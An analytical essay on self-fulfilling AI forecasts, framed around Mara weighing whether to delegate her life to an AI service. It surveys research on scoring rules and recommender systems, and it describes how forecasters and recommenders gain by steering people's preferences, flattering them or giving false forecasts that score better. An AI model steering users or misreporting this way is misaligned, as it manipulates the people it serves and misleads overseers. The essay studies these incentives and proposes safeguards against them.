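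Forecasts that lead to very different outcomes can also get the same expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect a run, and a published forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would make the probability of a run match the forecast. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so a forecaster choosing between those two by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one in which the bank probably survives.

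Mara would like to know how likely she would be to feel glad if she delegated without hearing a figure. That is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. In both examples, the likelihood could be almost anything, because *R* describes only how she responds to figures she hears.

### Exaggeration and retraining

A forecaster who wants the best score may not even choose a self-consistent forecast. Perdomo and colleagues make this precise by writing *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model *θ*. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the outcomes it helps to produce:

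PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the outcomes in *D*(*θ*). Unlike a test for optimality, a test for stability keeps those outcomes fixed, even though a different model would have produced different ones.

Their example is a biased coin, but it can be adapted to the company's customers. Suppose half the customers are easy-going and half are independent. If the company tells everyone they have a 50 per cent chance of being glad, 70 per cent of the easy-going customers and 30 per cent of the independent ones will be glad. For each percentage point the company raises or lowers a group's forecast, that group's real chance of being glad rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

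The stable forecasts are about 76.7 per cent for the easy-going group and 23.3 per cent for the independent one. Both are exactly right, and their expected Brier score is 0.179. If the company exaggerates by announcing 90 and 10 per cent, the real chances become 80 and 20 per cent, and the expected score improves to 0.170.

This happens because the announcement changes the outcomes. If they had stayed the same, announcing 90 and 10 would have worsened the score from 0.179 to 0.197. But the announcement makes the easy-going customers more likely to be glad and the independent ones more likely to be sorry. Both groups are then easier to predict, which more than makes up for the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering performative risk in this way "steering", and distinguish it from "learning", which means predicting better under current conditions.

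A proper scoring rule is meant to reward honest forecasts, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can fail in this way when forecasts affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it expresses complete certainty. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. They also design rules that reduce the problem for yes-or-no predictions.

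The company might simply retrain its model on the latest outcomes every year, without trying to exploit any of this. If it first tells the easy-going customers 70 per cent, 75 per cent of them will be glad. If it then announces 75, the share rises to 76.25, and after a few more rounds the announced and real figures are both about 76.7. Each round cuts the gap between them to a quarter of its size.

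Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges like this if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

where *ε* limits how much the outcomes move when the model changes, *γ* measures how strongly the loss curves, and *β* limits how quickly its slope changes. For a single probability and the Brier score, *γ* and *β* are equal. Retraining therefore settles down if changing the announced figure by one point always changes the real chance by less than one point.

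Repeatedly correcting the forecast may lead to a bad result, however. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable points converge to the highest possible performative risk. Something similar happens to Mara's company if *R*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. It first announces that 90 per cent will be glad, and 82 per cent are. When it lowers the forecast to 82 per cent, 75.6 per cent are glad. Each year the company seems to have been a little overconfident, and each correction makes the next customers less likely to be glad. Both figures approach 50 per cent, and as they do, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.154 to 0.25, the highest possible with this response.

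Researchers have found several ways to make models stabilize more reliably. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a retraining method that prevents large jumps between updates, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms will stabilize. These methods would help a company whose forecasts swing from year to year, but they give it no reason to prefer a stable forecast that leaves most customers glad over one that leaves most of them sorry.

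### Telling people how they will behave

How strong these effects would be for Mara depends on *R*. Nobody seems to have measured how a forecast changes people's satisfaction with delegating their lives. The closest detailed evidence comes from Bauer and Gill, who told people what an algorithm had predicted about their behaviour and then watched what they did.

They recruited 566 people online to play a borrower. An investor with 10 units of money could keep them or send them all to the borrower, who then received 30 units and could repay any amount, including nothing. A machine-learning model used some of the participants' earlier answers to questions about themselves to predict whether each would repay more than 10 units. The model was right about 63 per cent of the time when tested on people from an earlier study.

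One group heard no prediction and repaid 12.15 units on average. The other four groups heard a prediction and were told that it came from either the algorithm or human experts, and that the investor had or had not seen it before deciding.

| Source of the prediction | Investor saw it? | Average repayment after "more than 10" | Average repayment after "10 or less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
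| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

When the investor had seen the algorithm's prediction, a favourable one raised repayments by 10.7 per cent and an unfavourable one lowered them by 24.9 per cent. These changes are modest to medium in size, about 0.2 and 0.5 of the standard deviation in the group without predictions.

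The predictions mainly changed the behaviour of people the algorithm had misjudged. Among people who seemed inclined to repay generously, a prediction that they wouldn't do so lowered repayments from 13.73 to 9.49. Among people who seemed less inclined to, a prediction that they would do so raised repayments from 9.41 to 12.46. Correct predictions had no significant effect. As a result, disclosing the predictions to both sides made them 19.4 per cent more accurate than in the group that heard none.

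This is roughly what Mara should worry about, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Bauer and Gill used a survey question to work out who was inclined to repay, and it correctly classified only 63.4 per cent of the group without predictions, so some of the "wrong" predictions were probably right. Participants also had to say what they would repay under each prediction before learning which was real. Bauer and Gill cite evidence that this method is valid, but being asked both questions may have encouraged people to give different answers.

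Participants also guessed how much the investor expected back. Those who heard no prediction guessed 12.56 on average. Those who were told the algorithm's prediction was unfavourable guessed 9.14 if the investor hadn't seen it and 5.79 if he had. Once Bauer and Gill controlled for these guesses, the effect of the predictions on repayments nearly vanished. They suggest that the prediction acted as an anchor, and that an investor who sent the money despite a bad prediction gave people an excuse to keep more of it, since he apparently didn't expect much.

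People didn't use this excuse when the prediction came from human experts. They still thought the investor expected only 6.37 but repaid 12.03, almost as much as people who heard no prediction. Bauer and Gill think these people may have seen the investor's decision to ignore the experts as a kindness that deserved a reward.

The best comparison for Mara is the groups in which the investor hadn't seen the prediction, because nobody is lending her money. In those groups, the algorithm and the experts had very similar effects, which suggests that people don't anchor on a figure just because it comes from an AI. But across everyone in those groups whose prediction came from the algorithm, neither prediction had a statistically significant effect on repayments at the usual 0.05 level. The effects were significant only among people the algorithm seemed to have misjudged.

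They also appeared larger among people with low self-esteem. This is weak evidence because it comes from comparing smaller groups, but someone who wants to delegate because she doubts her own judgement may be more easily swayed than most.

### Ratings and feelings

Repaying money is a choice, whereas being glad is at least partly a feeling. Bauer and Gill mention experiments that come closer to measuring an effect on feelings. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that showing consumers a predicted rating could bias the rating they gave afterwards. They later found that recommendations affected how much people were willing to pay.

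Bias of this kind can also hide the system's mistakes. Suppose a system predicts five stars for a film that a subscriber would otherwise have given three. After seeing the prediction, she gives it four. The system records an error of one star instead of two, then trains on the four-star rating as if the prediction hadn't influenced it. If Mara's company trains its model on what customers say after hearing their forecasts, its data will have the same problem.

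When a prediction biases a subscriber's rating upward, she may have enjoyed the film more because she expected to, or she may have enjoyed it no more and just given it a higher number. To tell which, researchers would need evidence besides the rating, such as whether she watches the film again without being reminded of the prediction.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* and Poonsiriwong and colleagues' avatar trial provide more recent evidence that what an AI tells people about the future can affect their decisions. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) call on researchers to investigate and manage such effects.

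### From ten minutes to five years

Bauer and Gill's participants spent about ten minutes on the experiment, and each made a single decision with no reputation at stake. The experiment shows that hearing a prediction can change what someone does next, but not how much of that change would last five years. Bauer and Gill expect larger effects where people have more freedom to change the behaviour in question. Mara can say whatever she likes about the service, so if they are right, a forecast could affect what she says more than it affects her savings or her blood pressure.

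An effect on her feelings might fade, as most of the AI's effect on opinions did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Suppose that hearing the 92 per cent forecast initially raises Mara's chance of saying she is glad by 20 points, and that this effect halves every six months. After five years, it would be about 0.02 points, too small to matter.

But she could act on the forecast before it faded. Suppose 30 of every 100 new customers would normally leave during a difficult third month, but 15 of them stay because of an encouraging forecast. If 10 of those 15 come to like the service, the forecast has made 10 more people glad five years later, even if none of them remembers the figure. It has also kept the other five in an arrangement they don't like.

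The company could also renew the effect by repeating the forecast, for example in every monthly report. If it shows Mara the 92 per cent just above the question about whether she is glad, her answer may depend on a figure she saw seconds earlier. The laboratory results apply most directly to that situation, which the company could avoid by asking her without mentioning the forecast.

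## Checking whether the forecaster will also shape the outcome

If Mara delegates, the system that predicted she would be glad will choose where she lives, what work she takes and what it tells her about its own decisions. It will have five years to make its prediction come true. Hearing the figure might change her a little, but living with the system's choices could change her far more.

### Two ways to correct a prediction

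If a weather model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on days when it rains only 60 per cent of the time, someone could make its forecasts more accurate by correcting the model or, in principle, by making it rain more often on those days. Sharadin points out in *Predicting and Preferring* that a measure of accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Training a model only for accuracy therefore rewards it equally for fitting its predictions to the world and for fitting the world to its predictions.

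A model that predicts what people want can also affect what they want, whereas a weather model can't make it rain. If a music service predicts that you will like a singer, it plays you more of her songs, and people tend to come to like what they hear often.

Sharadin's main concern is programs that predict incapacitated patients' wishes. He imagines a doctor whose program, Happy Patient, predicts that a patient will prefer radiation to surgery. The patient prefers surgery, which lowers the program's accuracy score, so the doctor shows the patient gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps to change their mind. Sharadin accepts that predictions will sometimes change preferences as a side effect, but he thinks it is wrong to change someone's preferences in order to make a prediction accurate.

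A hospital can remove the doctor's incentive to shape preferences by making sure he gains nothing from the program's score. For a model, someone would have to show that its training gives it no such incentive. When Sharadin wrote, he knew of no proposal for showing this about any given model. He concludes that ethics boards should block trials on patients until researchers can do so.

Happy Patient only makes predictions, but Mara's service would also run her life, so the argument applies more strongly to the service. "Indifferent" may even be too mild, because forecasters get better Brier scores when outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose the company gives each of 1,000 customers a 92 per cent chance of being glad, but only 800 of them would be. It could lower its forecast to 80 per cent, or it could influence another 120 customers so that they end up glad. Its forecasts would be calibrated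 either way, but its expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16 with the lower forecast and about 0.074 if it influenced the customers.

Whether this matters depends on how the company trains the system. A model that learns once from stored records can't improve its training score by changing people, because the people in the records have already answered. The incentive to change people appears when the company trains the system on the outcomes of current customers, or tries several versions and keeps the most accurate. If one version happens to write more cheerful monthly reports, more of its customers may say they are glad, as it predicted. The company could then keep that version without anyone knowing why it did better.

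### When changing people pays

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this kind of incentive with simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to keep offering. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so they were easier to keep engaged. One recommender aimed only at the user's next choice, while another learned by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement. The second drove most users towards the same tastes.

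The researchers scored each recommender's suggestions by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommender stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender's aim | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
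| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that aimed at long-run engagement scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped to form and lowest when judged by the others. Mara's service could look just as good if the company judged it by later approval. The penalty removed most of the problem but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. It also worked when the recommender had to infer tastes from records of past choices. But the researchers designed the simulation so that the incentive would have an effect, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have.

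The penalty assumes that the users' original or undisturbed tastes are the right ones to protect. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences a system should satisfy when it can change them. One answer is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but after seeing it he rates each later one at 100. The total is positive after three, so a system that maximizes the total and plans that far ahead will change his preferences.

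Another answer is to judge the whole history by the person's final preferences, since people often judge better in hindsight. A company does this if it trains its system on customers' later approval. Carroll and colleagues say this gives the system "carte blanche" for influence, because what the person wanted earlier no longer counts. They think this approach resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them.

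Going by what the person wants at the start also has problems. Mara's service would then have an incentive to stop her from changing her mind, even if she had learned something that justified the change. The service could also make her miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

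The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues consider allows a system to act only if every self it could produce would find the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Mara's service fails this test on the scores used earlier, because she now gives the delegated life 3 and her present life 7. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it may be too restrictive. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, assuming that the system knows exactly what people prefer and how their preferences will change. Even then, each rule either risks harmful influence or prevents the system from doing much.

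### Advice, company and thumbs-ups

Real people do act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Lennart Luettgau, of the UK AI Security Institute, and colleagues, in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. Having to give reasons is thus some protection against a bad adviser. But once Mara had delegated a decision, the service could act without persuading her.

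People can also come to want an AI's company more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one version.

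Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. The difference in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Yet participants became sadder about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to their mental and social health.

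A company with a system like this could truthfully tell Mara that its customers would be sad to lose it, but that would be a poor reason to think the system had done them any good.

Ratings can be misleading too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, found a relatively small but meaningful number of exchanges that could disempower users in ways they would regret. In the feedback data, users gave these exchanges a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest that short-term ratings may be a bad basis for training, but also that people may have a robust desire to defer. If people do want to defer, many of those thumbs-ups may have been sincere.

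### Choosing the AI again

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a choice that people might make differently after trying an AI. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to either one for a five-minute text conversation. The AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

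Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. People who had talked to an AI were more likely to choose one whether they had originally wanted an AI or a human.

The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report show that most people in both groups had preferred an AI to begin with, so this may not mean that talking to an AI made people want to do it again.

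| Talked to | Preferred an AI before | Chose an AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the shift was therefore towards choosing humans, among people who had just talked to one. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. They are still good evidence that trying something for five minutes can affect which option people choose next, but they don't show that AI is especially good at getting people to choose it.

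The same researchers ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants could name more than one kind of partner for discussing personal issues. The share who named an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who named a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent.

| Assigned conversations | Named an AI before | Named an AI after | Change |
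|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted towards AI only when conversations turned personal. That needs some qualification, because people who could talk about anything shifted almost as much as those with personal topics. Emotional support made up 43.1 per cent of conversations in the personal group but only 9.6 per cent in the open-ended one. If personal conversations caused the shift, a fairly small number seems to have been enough. Mara would discuss her health, work and money with her service, so their conversations would rarely be impersonal.

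The trial measured what people said they would prefer, not whom they later confided in. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis includes only the 981 who finished the trial and met its conditions, which included using the chatbot enough. People who disliked talking to the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, so the results may underrepresent them.

### Three reasons she might approve

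Suppose Mara delegates her decisions to an AI and says five years later that she is glad. She may have discovered something good, such as how much she enjoys a week without paperwork. She may have grown used to the arrangement, as people get used to a noisy street. Or the AI may have steered her, perhaps by telling her about its successes but not its failures.

A person's unshaped judgement is the one she would reach without the AI's steering, and it includes liking whatever she would have got used to anyway. Only steering can therefore make her later approval differ from it. But approval that comes from habit is a weaker reason to delegate than approval that comes from discovering that a life suits her. If she would have grown equally fond of any tolerable life, her fondness for this one doesn't show that she should have chosen it.

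Mara would say "I'm glad" in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart from what she says. A company could distinguish them by changing one thing at a time for randomly chosen groups of customers.

| Reason for approval | What the company could vary | What it would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | How good the system's decisions are | Customers with better decisions approve more, even after seeing a full record of the failures |
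| Habit | Whether people delegate or carry on as before | Each group comes to prefer the life it was given |
| Steering | What the system says about its decisions, keeping the decisions the same | Customers who get flattering reports approve more |

If 90 per cent of customers who receive flattering reports approve and only 60 per cent of those who receive plain ones do, the flattery accounts for 30 percentage points of approval. A break from the service would also help show whether approval comes from habit. In the first week, Mara might miss the service because it was good or because she was out of practice at making decisions. After six months of making them herself, the second reason should matter much less.

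Kirk and colleagues' trial resembles the test for steering. The warmer versions made people feel more understood and sadder to stop using them, but people didn't find them more helpful, so better help doesn't explain the extra attachment. Warmth might have been valuable in itself, as it is in a friend, but then it is a little surprising that four weeks of it had no detectable effect on people's health.

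Shi and colleagues' five-minute conversations look more like discovery, because they were too short for anyone to form a habit. People who talked to an AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. People who talked to a human found that person 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. Many participants seem to have corrected mistaken expectations, and neither the AI nor the human listeners were told to persuade them to talk again.

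But a rating of "supportive" may measure only how pleasant the conversation was. The AI wrote about 57 words per message and the human listeners about 15, and its instructions suggested validating people's feelings. Flattery would probably have raised the rating too. People's earlier preferences also affected their ratings. The AI got better ratings than humans for empathy and enjoyment only from people who had wanted an AI, even though an automated judge rated its replies equally empathetic whichever partner people had wanted.

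The 28-day trial gives some evidence against one version of the habit explanation, that regularly using ChatGPT is enough to make people keener to discuss personal issues with it. People with non-personal topics also used it every day, and they became no keener to do so. But people with personal topics may have got used to confiding in it.

It is harder here to tell whether the AI discovered people's preferences or steered them. People whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of validation at random, and people who already liked confiding in an AI may have given it more feelings to validate. A better test would randomly vary how much the AI validates people and check some weeks later whether the problems they discussed had improved.

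The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) has some evidence of this kind. People who used AI for social and emotional support became more comfortable seeking its help, which fits all three explanations. Some also said that the AI's suggestions had improved their relationships with other people. This is better evidence of discovery because it concerns something outside the conversations, although it still relies on participants' own reports.

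### How much her approval would tell her

Steering limits what Mara could learn from even a perfect forecast of her approval. Suppose that half of the company's customers would favour the delegated life in their unshaped judgement, and that 95 per cent of them approve after five years. Suppose that 85 per cent of the other half also approve, because the system has steered them. If Mara somehow knew for certain that she would approve, the likelihood ratio would be

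95/85 ≈ 1.12.

Her probability that she would favour the life in her unshaped judgement would rise from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 85), or about 53 per cent.

The company's actual forecast is less certain than that. If she turned out not to approve, her probability would be 5/(5 + 15), or 25 per cent. Suppose that the 92 per cent is well calibrated as a forecast of her approval, and that it bears on her unshaped judgement only through that approval. Her probability is then

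0.92 × 0.528 + 0.08 × 0.25 ≈ 0.506.

The forecast has moved her from 50 per cent to about 51, and a perfect forecaster could add only two more points.

Nobody has measured these rates for delegation, and the result depends heavily on how well steering works. The next table varies only the share of people who approve but would have disapproved without steering.

| Approve despite an unfavourable unshaped judgement | Approve among all customers | Mara's probability if she knows she will approve |
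|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.5% | 76% |
| 60% | 77.5% | 61% |
| 85% | 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |

In this table, the company's approval figure rises as it becomes less informative. But high approval isn't by itself a sign of steering. If 92 per cent of customers would favour the life in their unshaped judgement, and 95 per cent of those customers approve but only 30 per cent of the others do, overall approval is again about 90 per cent. In that case, Mara should be quite optimistic before she hears any forecast about herself. She can't tell which situation she is in from the approval figure alone, so she would need the results of tests like the ones above.

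Approval could even count against the service. If steering were most effective on the people the service suited least, 95 per cent of them might approve, compared with 85 per cent of the people it suited. Learning that she would approve would then lower Mara's probability that the service suits her from 50 to 47 per cent. The thumbs-ups in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that this could happen in practice, although they measure people's immediate reactions rather than their views after five years.

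### If no judgement is unshaped

All of this assumes that people can make an unshaped judgement, and one could object that nobody ever has. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology and economics that people form their preferences by interacting with the world. People often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. They also like a medical treatment better when they are told how many patients survive than when they are told how many die, so even asking people what they want can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

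Mara's unshaped judgement is the one she would reach without the system's steering. It still reflects the influence of her sister and her years at the hospital. Similarly, a medical trial compares people who took the drug with people who didn't, while everything else continues to affect both groups.

Choosing what to compare the service with is harder. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence by comparing a person's preferences with those she would have had if the system had done nothing. This comparison would also count what Mara learns from living the delegated life as influence, since she would never live that life if the service did nothing. She needs to compare the service with one that makes the decisions but doesn't try to affect what she thinks of them.

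Such a service would still change her. If it moved her to the coast because the rent was low, she might take up swimming and come to love living there. Under Sharadin's distinction, this change would be a side effect. It would not be a side effect if the service moved her because people by the sea give higher approval ratings. To tell the two apart, the company could ask whether the system would have made the same decision if her approval had played no part in its training.

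Mara also doesn't need a perfectly neutral comparison. Kirk and colleagues had no version of their model that was free of all influence, but they could still see what happened as they made it more relationship-seeking. If approval of the service rises from 60 to 75 to 90 per cent as its reports become more flattering, then flattery accounts for at least some of the approval.

Kanwal and Tran would allow a system to change people but limit how it may do so. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, requires that the person doesn't reject the course of events when she looks back with the preferences she ends up with. This is too weak by itself, because a system that had successfully steered Mara would pass. They also want limits on manipulation and on distorting what people believe, and most of the protection would have to come from those.

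The objection still has some force. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, often say that a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2019 paper that takes its title from this phrase, L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider what happens to this standard when people's preferences depend on the nudge. If Mara would prefer her present life after carrying on with it, but the delegated life after delegating, then either choice would be right as judged by herself, and the standard doesn't settle which preference should count.

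Ruling out steering narrows the range of people Mara might become, but may still leave more than one. A service that moved her to the coast and one that found her a job near her sister might both be honest, yet she might love the first life and regret the second. There would then be no single unshaped judgement to forecast. If 7 of 10 honest ways of running the service would leave her in favour, and she has no idea which one she would get, 70 per cent is a reasonable estimate of her chance of approving. A company that steered its customers could truthfully report a higher approval rate, such as 95 per cent.

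## Designing forecasts that deserve trust, and weighing one

A company that wanted Mara to be able to rely on its forecasts would have to change how it makes them and how it checks whether earlier ones came true. Six steps would deal with most of the faults described so far. They are in this order because the later ones are hard to do without the earlier ones.

| Step | Fault it removes | Main cost |
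|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the outcome in advance and have an outsider measure it | The company can decide afterwards what "glad" meant | Some of what matters to Mara is hard to measure |
| 2. Forecast refusing as well as accepting | She might be glad whichever she chose | Someone has to follow people who declined |
| 3. Separate the forecaster from the operator and from any gain in sign-ups | The forecaster profits from good news, or can bring it about | The forecaster knows less about each customer |
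| 4. Seal the forecasts of a random share of users | Hearing the figure may change the outcome | Those users decide without a forecast |
| 5. Score the forecasts over years | Early enthusiasm passes for lasting approval | The model may be out of date before the results arrive |
| 6. Question users after a period with the service off | Habit and steering inflate approval | Users go without the service for months |

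### Writing the question down first

The outsider might settle on this question: "Five years after joining, and after six months with the service off, will this customer tell an interviewer that she would rather have delegated than carried on as before?" It leaves the company little room to reinterpret the result, and it covers customers who left early. But it still concerns what Mara will say, so the other steps are meant to bring her answer closer to the judgement she would make without the service's influence.

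The outsider also has to keep the answers away from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of forecasting whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had been betting on this and explaining their bets online since May 2023, so a language model that matched the market's accuracy might have copied the market. The company's model could also seem as good as experienced counsellors because its input included their notes on the same customers.

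### Forecasting both lives

A pair of forecasts shows whether Mara would be glad either way, and it also removes part of the self-fulfilling problem. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If a forecaster predicts many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few, but if the forecaster predicts few, the government does nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" can be, because the forecast affects which policy the government picks and not what happens under each policy.

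This works only if the forecast affects the outcome by influencing the choice and in no other way. Mara's figure could also affect how she feels once she has delegated, so a pair of forecasts helps her less than it helps the government.

The pair also gives the forecaster a reason to lie, which Boeken and colleagues illustrate with an example from Othman and Sandholm. To apply it to Mara, suppose her real chance of being glad is 50 per cent if she delegates and 25 per cent if she carries on, and she takes whichever option has the higher forecast. A forecaster who tells her the truth has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20 per cent for delegating and 25 per cent for carrying on, she carries on, and the expected score improves to about 0.19 because the outcome of carrying on is easier to predict. Nobody discovers that the 20 per cent was false, since she never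 delegates.

A lottery would help if more people apply than the service can take. The company could draw names, and the outsider could question the losers on the same dates as the winners. According to Boeken and colleagues, an earlier proposal by Chen and others restores the incentive to forecast honestly by dividing each score by the person's chance of getting that option. With a one-in-ten chance of a place, each winner's score counts ten times. The forecaster can then no longer escape the penalty for a false forecast of 20 per cent, which has an expected score of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the true forecast. Mara probably won't leave her own decision to chance, but she can use the results of a lottery that other people entered.

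### How to pay the forecaster

A separate forecaster can't arrange Mara's life to fit a prediction and needn't have a stake in whether she signs up. But someone still has to reward the forecaster or train the model, and rewarding accuracy alone leaves an incentive to push her towards the more predictable life.

One could reward the forecaster according to how well a person's choice turns out, so that both benefit when she chooses well. Boeken and colleagues add a small reward for accuracy, too small for the forecaster to gain by changing her choice. This suits someone choosing between two marketing campaigns. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that it can fail when the outcome changes what the person values or how honestly she can report it. A forecaster rewarded for Mara's later approval would do best by steering her towards whichever life she was more likely to come to approve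 of.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers penalising forecasters who fail an audit. Suppose Mara's real chance of being glad is 70 per cent, and each point of exaggeration raises it by half a point. Under a light penalty, a forecaster paid by the Brier score does best by telling her 80 per cent. If the penalty is five times as heavy, the best forecast is 72 per cent. Chan proves that no penalty fully removes the exaggeration while pay depends on accuracy. Paying a flat fee does remove it, because the forecaster can then gain only by avoiding the penalty. This could work for a human adviser on a salary, but Chan doesn't know how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The auditor would also need some idea of the true probability, which is what Mara hired the forecaster to estimate.

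Hudson proposes making two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus its rival's, and Mara believes the more favourable forecast for each option. In the earlier case, her real chances are 50 per cent if she delegates and 25 per cent if she carries on. If both forecasters give 20 per cent for delegating, she carries on and they tie. But either could win by giving 50 per cent, because she would then delegate, and the honest forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.25 against its rival's 0.34. Neither forecaster gains by steering her towards the option that is easier to predict, because it is easier for the rival too.

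In Hudson's experiments, a simulated person chose among eight actions using the forecasts of neural networks. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to influence the choice. Their forecasts became more accurate for the action the person took but less accurate overall, and the person's results stopped improving early. Competition between networks prevented this, and also reversed it in networks that had already learned to influence the choice. However, these were toy problems, and the theory assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If two models made the same errors about delegation, competition would not correct them. Competition also encourages honest forecasts only of the outcome that someone measures. If that outcome is Mara's later approval, an operator can still inflate it by steering her.

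Sharadin wanted someone to show that a model's training gives it no incentive to change people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out a condition of roughly this kind. If two predictors are equally good, training must not favour one because of its predictions' effects. One test is to swap two outcomes that were equally likely beforehand, such as Mara being glad and Mara being sorry, and see whether training would then have favoured a different predictor. The condition applies only to training, so the finished model may still make lopsided errors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

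### Forecasts that nobody reads

A sealed forecast is one that somebody records in advance and keeps from the person it concerns until the outcome is known. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build a whole training method on this idea. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. Usually people read its answer, and it earns nothing. Occasionally a random mechanism hides the answer from everybody, waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If *F* is the quantity in question and *E* is the event that the mechanism hides the answer, the best answer is

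E(*F* | *E*),

the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't gain by influencing its readers, because it earns a reward only when it has none.

One experiment used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of its usual profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would normally make 6, the correct unread prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

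Mara is in the same position as those investors. If 70 of every 100 people with a sealed forecast of 70 per cent turn out to be glad, the forecaster is good at predicting people who never heard their forecast. Once Mara hears "70 per cent", her chance of being glad could be higher or lower than that.

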